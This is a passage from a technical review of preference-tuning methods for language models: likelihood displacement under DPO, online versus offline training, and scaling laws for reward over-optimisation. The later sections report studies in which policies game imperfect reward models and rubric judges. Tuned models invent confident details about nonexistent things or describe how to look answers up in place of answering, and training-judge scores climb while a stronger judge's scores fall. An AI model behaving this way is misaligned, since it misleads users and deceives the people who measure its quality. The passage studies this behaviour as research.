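Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. They sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt, marked refusals as preferred to compliant answers, used a reward model to break ties, and trained each model on these pairs with DPO. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell similarly on test prompts.

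For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals. DPO therefore raised the probability of one refusal relative to another, much as it had raised "No" relative to "Never", and refusals lost probability to compliant answers. The models had generated these answers themselves, so sampling from the model being trained does not prevent the problem.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on this small set avoided the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell when they kept more.

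The filter discards at least 85% of the data. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use the similar pairs instead of discarding them. Their method makes small random changes to the weights, checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the results into an update.

### Supporting the preferred answer

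The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term on the preferred answer, as ORPO does. The developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron also did this, according to Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the preferred answer falls below its reference probability. With h for the gap between the two log-ratios, its loss is

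−log σ(β(h − λ max(0, −log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)))))

For the policy with log-probabilities of −45 and −55, h is 7 and the preferred answer's log-ratio is −3. With λ = 5, the penalty is 15. Subtracting it from h gives −8, which raises the loss from 0.40 to 1.17. The policy with −40 and −50 has no penalty.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, attribute displacement to the cancellation of Z, which leaves the loss with no information about answers outside the pair, such as B in the earlier example where the data compared only A with C. Their remedy, N-DPO, penalises changes in the pair's total probability:

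λ (log((p_w + p_l) / (p_w,ref + p_l,ref)))²

Each p is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, because the probability of a whole answer is too sensitive to length. If both answers in the worked example have 20 tokens, the penalty is 0.088λ for the policy with −45 and −55, but only 0.002λ for the one with −40 and −50.

Im and colleagues compared these remedies after training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the percentage-point change in the average score on seven tests of common sense and reasoning.

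| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: win rate | Llama-3.1-8B: change on tests | Mistral-7B: win rate | Mistral-7B: change on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.84% | 0 | 18.17% | 0 |
| DPO | 21.72% | −3.25 | 23.66% | −2.80 |
| DPO with SFT term | 4.12% | +0.53 | 20.11% | +3.88 |
| DPO-Positive | 15.92% | +1.38 | 18.22% | +0.81 |
| N-DPO | 24.97% | +3.04 | 25.48% | −0.98 |

The SFT term and DPO-Positive preserved test scores but lost much or all of DPO's gain in win rate. The 4.12% is so low that the run probably failed. N-DPO had the best win rates on both models, but it has an extra setting, λ, to tune.

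The results are more convincing than the explanation, because two long answers account for almost none of a language model's total probability, and keeping their share constant does little by itself to protect other answers. The penalty more likely works through individual tokens. Its gradient is strongest for the least likely tokens in the pair, so when the pair's total probability has dropped, the penalty mainly raises the probabilities of those tokens.

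### Changing the divergence or the weights

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL divergence itself. They consider penalties of the form

Σ_y π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective, in which the sum covers only the answers in the dataset. The function t log t is lowest at t = 1/e, or 0.37, so this partial penalty favours cutting the recorded answers to 37% of their reference probability and giving the rest to unrecorded ones. If some unrecorded answer has at least as high a reward, every recorded answer ends at 37% or less, including the preferred one.

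To avoid this, f must have its minimum at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues choose f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at 1. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, has an implicit reward of β(log t)/t. This amounts to DPO with a β that grows as an answer becomes less likely. At a log-ratio of −3, the implicit reward is about −60β, compared with −3β in DPO, so SquaredPO penalizes a fall in the preferred answer's probability far more.

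They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and compared its summaries with the starting model's:

| Epochs of training | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Preferred answers also became less likely under SquaredPO, but the drop was smaller than under DPO. Of the preferred answers whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.6% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

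The experiment shows that SquaredPO withstands long training, but it does not show that SquaredPO produces better answers, because neither method improved much on the starting model. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on f is necessary, but they do not prove that it is sufficient. Their proof also does not establish which optimum training will approach, because the DPO loss can be derived from both the ordinary objective and the flawed one.

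*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the loss but reweights the two parts of its gradient. DPO gives equal weight to raising the preferred answer and lowering the rejected one, which makes both fall in the gradient example with a dot product of 5. If the preferred answer gets 1.5 times the weight of the rejected one, it changes by +1 and the rejected answer by −1.5. The paper derives the range of weight ratios for which the preferred answer rises and the rejected one falls, which is 1.25 to 1.8 in this example. Below that range both answers fall, and above it both rise. The paper's method, reward calibration, moves the ratio towards ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, which is 1.5 here and lies inside the range whenever the range exists.

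Calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.26% to 36.44% on Mistral-7B. But most other methods scored about 36% on that model without calibration, so calibration mainly fixed a DPO run that had gone wrong. The average rose only from 44.80% to 45.28% on Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO worked. The condition also covers only the two answers in a pair over one small step, so it does not control which other answers gain probability.

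### When displacement is harmless

DPO often improves a model while making the preferred answers less likely. Part of the reason is that a few tokens can account for most of the drop. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, Im and colleagues found that most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in each answer had typically lost about 10 nats. A drop of that size in one token makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write nearly all the rest the same way.

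The downward push may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that it may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a third loss, and found that the runs with the most likely preferred answers did not have the best win rates. A slight fall in the likelihood of preferred answers was associated with more varied output and better answers to new prompts, while a large fall was associated with worse answers. Recall of facts, however, was better when preferred answers stayed likely.

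Shi and colleagues propose watching the ten most likely tokens at each position to tell when the preferred answer's probability has fallen too far. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy over these tokens rose and then fell, often peaking when the win rate did. With the third loss, the warning sign was a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which made the output more random. These are correlations across training runs, so they are better evidence for early stopping than for any particular cause.

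Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, argue that displacement "in isolation, is not pathological" and that the danger depends on how strongly the loss keeps pushing the preferred and rejected answers apart. They trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback with DPO and with a loss that uses the average log-probability per token. DPO's gradient nearly vanishes once the preferred answer leads by about 0.3 nats per token, whereas the other loss's gradient, at the setting they used, did not do so until the lead was about 42. Under that loss, 97% of the probability lost by other tokens went to a single token, "Conf", and 99% of sampled answers were repetitive or nearly empty. Under DPO, the figures were 4% and 3%, and a reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's 68% of the time. Training for three times as long lowered this only to 66%.

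The remedies that support the preferred answer did not fully control the more aggressive loss. On a dataset of ranked driving decisions, 71% to 81% of the lost probability still ended up on one token in runs with an SFT term, N-DPO or DPO-Positive. However, only 2% of sampled answers were degenerate with the SFT term, compared with 18% for N-DPO and 24% for DPO-Positive.

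## Does sampling new answers during training beat learning from fixed pairs?

Offline DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset, while PPO learns from new answers that the model generates during training. In most published comparisons, this online training produces better models, though often by a small margin. The reason is not obvious, because PPO's reward model is usually trained on the same preference pairs that DPO uses.

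### PPO against DPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared PPO and DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. They also tested iterated DPO, which repeatedly samples answers from the latest model, labels them and runs DPO on the new pairs.

| Task and model | Measure | Starting model | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, Llama 2 7B | Score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
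| Safety, Llama 2 7B | Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS introductory problems, Code Llama 34B | Problems solved in 5 attempts | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | Problems solved with 10 submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

PPO had the best result on every measure except the share of safe answers. In GPT-4's direct comparisons of the dialogue answers, PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

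The programming results probably overstate DPO's weakness. On CodeContests, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and the resulting model wrote meaningless fragments of code, so the 0.0% result looks like a failed run. On APPS, iterated DPO sampled five programs per problem, but when all five failed, it used a solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. Many of its pairs may have contained a program unlike anything the model would write. PPO also received the test results directly as its reward, so these experiments don't show how well PPO works with a learned reward model.

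PPO needed careful tuning too. With a batch size of 64, it cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, on five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both methods. PPO's average score across six benchmark categories was higher than DPO's on all five datasets, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.7. They also report two different averages, 62.2 and 61.7, for the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback, so the variation between runs may be nearly as large as the gap between methods.

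PPO's clearest advantage over DPO was in coding, where it scored higher on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where DPO greatly reduced safety and PPO reduced it less. On the other four datasets, PPO was about 0.2 points worse than DPO in safety. It also scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average ranged from 54.7 with Chatbot Arena to 61.0 with UltraFeedback, a difference of 6.3 points.

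### Keeping the loss and changing the data

PPO and DPO differ both in their losses and in where their training answers come from. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separates these two differences by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. The offline runs used a fixed dataset, while the online runs sampled pairs from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model trained on that dataset. A larger "gold" preference model, with 11 billion parameters, labelled the fixed dataset and evaluated the final answers.

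They trained policies of 770 million parameters on four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Online training generally won more comparisons than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. They tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs, so tuning is unlikely to explain online training's advantage.

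Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, made a similar comparison with the DPO loss. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint and training them on the same pairs. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO with the same hyperparameters and number of gradient steps. It also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human judgements.

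### Why the gap is surprising

Sampling new answers from the policy adds no information about what labellers want, because the reward model labels those answers, and everything it learned about human preferences during its training came from the original pairs. Swamy and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any.

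They also prove that the two approaches produce the same policy under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

Swamy and colleagues came close to these conditions by using a reward model that was the same network as the policy with one extra layer. They still found a gap, so either training doesn't reach the ideal optimum or the two models learn different things from the same pairs.

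### Coverage and the policy's own samples

One explanation is that offline training needs data about every answer the policy might give. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, pairs that compared only A with C left the probability of B unconstrained. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO can reach by exactly optimising a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minimisers that PPO cannot reach this way. In a small simulation with eight possible answers to each prompt, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the data.

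Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that DPO can produce a policy with infinite KL divergence from the reference model even when it fits the recorded answers almost perfectly. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The tilted policy gives the first two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If DPO's implicit rewards for both are too low by just 0.05, then at β = 0.1 both probabilities are multiplied by exp(−0.5), or 0.61. They fall to 0.36 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.39 goes to the third answer. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference model never gives that answer.

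A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could be large. If the reference probability of the third answer were one in a billion, the divergence would be about 7.5 nats.

A penalty on the policy's own samples prevents this. Once the policy starts giving the third answer, that answer appears in the training batches with a large log-ratio, and the penalty pushes its probability back down. DPO doesn't make this correction because it computes log-ratios only for recorded answers.

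The penalty also limits the divergence of the optimal policy. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. The reference model pays no penalty, so the value of its objective is at least −R. The optimal policy must do at least as well, and its average reward cannot exceed R:

R − β KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ −R

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

Song and colleagues use this limit to prove that online training needs a weaker coverage condition than DPO. DPO's guarantee requires global coverage, meaning that no possible policy gives any answer more than C times as often as the reference model does. The bound on DPO's shortfall from the best policy is proportional to C. For online training, the coverage condition has to hold only for policies within the KL limit.

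Neither guarantee is tight enough to give a good estimate of the gap in practice. With 10^100 possible answers, at least one has a reference probability of 10^−100 or less, so C is at least 10^100 under global coverage. The online limit is also loose. With scores between −2 and 2 and β = 0.1, it is 40 nats, which would allow a policy to always give an answer that the reference model gives with probability 4 × 10^−18. The limit also requires bounded scores, because an enormous score for an unseen answer could outweigh the penalty.

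A more practical test is to add the missing penalty to DPO. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which Song and colleagues propose, trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss but also samples answers from the policy to compute a KL penalty. Nobody has to label these samples. On the Reddit summarisation task, GPT-4 compared the results with reference summaries:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
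|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO improved the summaries while keeping the models closer to the reference, so weak control of the divergence seems to hurt DPO. However, Song and colleagues note that HyPO's win rate is below PPO's.

An experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that coverage is not the full explanation. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new model on them as a fixed dataset. This gave offline training exactly the same coverage as online training, but it brought little improvement except on the chat data. If they had kept the original order, the new model would have repeated the online run step for step. Slight shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers need only be close to those the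 current policy would give.

High-quality answers did not make up for this mismatch. When both answers in every pair came from a fully trained online policy, offline training barely improved the starting model. Pairs with at least one answer from the starting model worked better.

Coverage may matter more in other settings. Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the better answer in each pair. With that loss, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With the IPO loss, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed on two of three tasks as the policy grew, up to 11 billion parameters. The gap between ordinary offline data and online training narrowed more slowly.

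### Is checking easier than generating?

Swamy and colleagues propose that the two-stage method works better because a good reward model is simpler than a good policy. In their maze example, checking that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall is easier than knowing which way to turn at every point. Similarly, a reward model for summaries gives one score to a finished text, while a policy must choose well at every token.

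If simpler functions take fewer examples to learn, the reward model will learn more from the same pairs than the policy would. Online training then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs but aren't optimal for any simple reward.

In their direct comparisons, reward models that score the whole answer predicted held-out preferences better than models that add up token log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The ranking was the same when each model picked the best of many sampled summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better, which suggests that judging these summaries is fairly easy.

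They also tested several rival explanations:

- Nearly tripling the online data with extra prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that redundant samples simply make optimisation easier.
- Online DPO still improved on offline DPO when all the original pairs came from the SFT model, so the benefit does not depend on giving the reward model a wide range of data.
- The gap remained when they measured the training objective itself instead of asking GPT-4o, so it was not just a matter of pleasing the judge.

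The explanation is plausible, but the shuffling experiment suggests that it is incomplete and that the source of the answers matters as well as who labels them. A separate preference model had labelled the shuffled pairs, so offline training already used that model's simpler judgements, yet it usually did worse than online training.

Continuous sampling may not be necessary. Swamy and colleagues sampled all the answers for an iteration of online DPO before training on them, and still got a clear gain. Their samples came from the model they were about to train, while most of the shuffled pairs came from later versions of a different run. Together, the experiments favour using a separate reward model to label answers close to the current policy.

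### Iterated and online DPO

Several methods sample new answers during training without using PPO's value model. Iterated DPO collects a new dataset in each round, while fully online DPO samples new pairs for every batch. Lambert describes discriminator-guided DPO (D2PO), in which a reward model regularly labels new answers during training. Online and offline training therefore differ by degree, depending on how often the developer refreshes the data.

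| Method | Answers | Source of labels | Models needed during updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed | Existing pairs | Policy |
| HyPO | Fixed, plus unlabelled samples | Existing pairs | Policy and reference model |
| Iterated DPO | New in each round | Reward model, people or tests | Policy |
| Online DPO | New in each batch | Usually a reward model | Policy, reference model and reward model |
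| PPO | New in each batch | Reward model or tests | Policy, reference model, value model and any reward model |

The table assumes that developers compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance wherever the answers are fixed before the updates begin.

Safety experiments by Xu and colleagues show that fresh data can make a model's answers much safer. DPO on the original pairs produced 55.4% safe answers when the starting model had been trained on unrelated instructions. First fine-tuning that model on safe answers from the preference dataset raised the figure to 71.8%. Iterated DPO reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two. But helpfulness hardly changed over four rounds and stayed far below PPO's.

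### Costs and choices

Generating answers takes up most of the time in online training. Ivison and colleagues report that it took more than 95% of PPO's training time. On about 61,000 UltraFeedback examples, DPO took 9 hours, while PPO with a 13-billion-parameter policy and reward model took three days on 128 TPU chips, after roughly 10 hours of reward-model training.

Generating answers in larger batches cut one PPO run from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 on the same data, so PPO's lead shrank from 0.7 points to 0.1.

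Offline DPO is a reasonable choice when compute is limited and the pairs resemble the model's own answers. It also lets developers test new data quickly, which Lambert gives as a reason they still use it despite slightly worse results. If the pairs come from very different models, a round or two of iterated DPO is a sensible next step, provided the developer can label new answers reliably.

PPO and its variants make most sense when a program can check the answers, or when the developer has many relevant prompts but no preference pairs for them. Ivison and colleagues used PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and unlabelled prompts from the GSM8K training set, and raised accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 46% to 62%. Extra prompts don't always help. When the same group added mathematics and coding prompts to general training of a Llama 3 model, its average score fell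 to 58.9, below the 61.3 it had before preference tuning.

Developers can also use the methods in sequence. The Allen Institute for AI trained two families of open models, Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025), with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this order, the method that needs less compute comes first, and the compute-heavy sampling starts from a model that already answers fairly well.

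## How far can a model be optimised before the true reward falls?

Online and offline training can both over-optimise an imperfect reward. The true reward usually rises with the proxy at first, then levels off or falls while the proxy keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The KL divergence at which the true reward stops rising varies with the reward model, the amount of preference data and the training method.

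### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Tracking the true reward through a training run would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

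They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO and best-of-n. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, except in a separate experiment. Best-of-n doesn't train the policy. It samples n answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

With both methods, the average gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. One prompt in the best-of-n runs was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10 the top-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times as high but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 the gold score was back up to 0.55. Scores for single questions are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

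### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues fitted a short formula to each method. Write d for the square root of KL(π‖π_ref) and R for the gain in gold score over the starting model:

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n

R = d(a − b log d) for PPO

The constants a and b come from fitting the curves. They are written α and β in the paper, but this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly that rise slows.

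A simple calculation suggests why the formulas use d rather than the KL divergence. If the rewards of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tilted policy raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) nats. The gain is therefore σ√(2KL), which is linear in d. In the experiments, the proxy scores rose roughly linearly in d, while the gold scores bent downwards.

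The true reward peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is a − 2bd for best-of-n and a − b − b log d for PPO.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at the peak | a²/(4b²) | exp(2a/b − 2) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b exp(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/(2b), which a figure caption in the paper mistakenly gives as the maximum score itself.

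The next table shows the gains for invented constants, with a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 for PPO.

| KL (nats) | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 100 | out of reach | 0.39 |

Best-of-n peaks at 4 nats here, and PPO peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 0.90.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. The PPO formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

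Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimisation before the true reward fell. For PPO, every proxy size could be fitted with the same coefficient a, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small drop in b moves the peak a long way because b appears in the exponent of the formula for the peak's position. In the invented example, lowering b from 0.20 to 0.15 moves PPO's peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the gain at the peak from 0.90 to 1.55.

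More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not raise it.

Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher score and gained less from optimisation.

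The PPO formula also predicts a benefit from retraining the reward model along the way. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and every stage follows the same curve, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)) = d(a − b log d) + b d log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It can't keep growing with k forever, because the formula does not hold over very short distances. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

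### The divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone, but it still changes the distribution of answers, so it has a KL divergence from the reference model. To find it, rank all possible answers by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction of the reference model's samples that score no higher than a given answer. For one random sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, the probability that u is below some value v is v^n, since all n samples must fall below v. The density is therefore n u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm:

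KL = log n + (n − 1) E(log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. The divergence is about 1.8 nats at n = 16, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats, so if the true reward starts to fall at a high divergence, reaching that point may take too many samples to be practical.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes that u varies continuously, which fails when a few answers carry much of the probability. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, best-of-n can at most make it always give the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n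 increases.

The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely answer. With n = 16 and δ at one in a million, this bound is about 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for long answers and moderate n, but not for yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

### Why divergence cannot compare methods

PPO moves much further from the reference model than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with RLOO and a small KL penalty. The policies ended 112 to 261 nats from their starting points, while best-of-n with n = 256 reached at most 4.5 nats. The gold score did not fall within the best-of-n range.

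This is partly because best-of-n can only choose among the starting model's own answers, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, PPO's divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Some of that divergence may have no effect on quality. For example, if a policy learns to open every answer with a harmless phrase that the reference model would use once in a million answers, that adds 13.8 nats. Yet a change of well under 1 nat could make a rare harmful answer fairly common.

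Gao and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal proxy scores, and the two looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

Wang and colleagues compared best-of-n and reinforcement learning at an equal divergence of 4 nats, using four combinations of policy and proxy. They measured the share of the gain in proxy reward that had no matching gain in gold reward. This share ranged from 24% to 37% for best-of-n and from −14% to 45% for reinforcement learning. A negative share means that the gold reward rose more than the proxy reward.

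Even within one method, divergence may not show whether a model is over-optimised. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, researchers trained Pythia models online with an entropy bonus and no reference model in the objective. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at divergences where the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models did not immediately collapse. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that two policy sizes peaked at almost the same point, though the objectives differed.

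### What the policy learns to exploit

Ordinary noise in the reward model can explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but not, by itself, why it falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance. An answer whose proxy reward is 2 points above average then has an expected true reward 1 point above average, and noise accounts for the other point. Selecting harder still raises the true reward, but only half as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to optimisation producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores stop tracking quality. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers.

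Wang and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the reward model. They trained two proxies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, that each agreed with the gold reward on 79.8% of held-out pairs. They then tuned Qwen and Llama policies against both proxies and asked the tuned models about laws, studies and towns that do not exist.

| Model | Invented details about things that do not exist | Left ordinary factual questions unanswered |
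|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy before tuning | 83% | 10% |
| Llama policy before tuning | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 17% | 67% |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen proxy gave high scores to confident details, true or not. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, so the policies learned to explain how to look something up instead of answering. Both proxies had the same accuracy on held-out pairs, so that measure could not have revealed this difference.

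The gold reward levelled off in these runs and barely fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. A developer watching only the proxy reward would have seen steady progress, but 41% to 66% of the proxy's final gain had no matching gain in gold reward.

Over-optimisation also occurs when a written list of criteria, or rubric, replaces the learned reward model. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini to check each answer against a rubric for its prompt. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on new kinds of questions. On difficult medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step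 600.

If one judge were too generous, its whole curve would be higher, but that could not make the other judge's curve fall. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step makes a shortcut that satisfies one criterion less reliable. Yang and colleagues found that this reduced the fall on science questions only from 21.5 points to 16.4.

### The same hump without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its results can follow the same curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. SLiC is a related method whose loss is zero once the margin between the preferred and rejected responses reaches a fixed size. They tried seven values of β for each method, and GPT-4 compared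 the summaries with human-written ones.

With all three methods, the win rate generally rose and then fell as the model diverged from the reference model. When the penalty was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO usually stayed closer to the reference model at a given β, and the win rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO fell little or not at all.

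Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates surprisingly well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as the divergence grows, but they don't show which formula is right. Neither formula can hold at every divergence, because a win rate must stay between 0% and 100%.

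Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training measurements did not show where it peaked. The win rate also rose and then fell as the preferred answers became less likely, so some likelihood displacement accompanied improvement. To find the best checkpoint, a developer has to generate answers during training and have a person or another model judge them.

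Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward to gaps in the preference data. They illustrated this with a small network that chose among short sequences and learned from a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the peak, but found no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best attainable gain grows in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence.

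The proof applies to a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a new prompt, and the reference policy chooses among the relevant answers without regard to reward.

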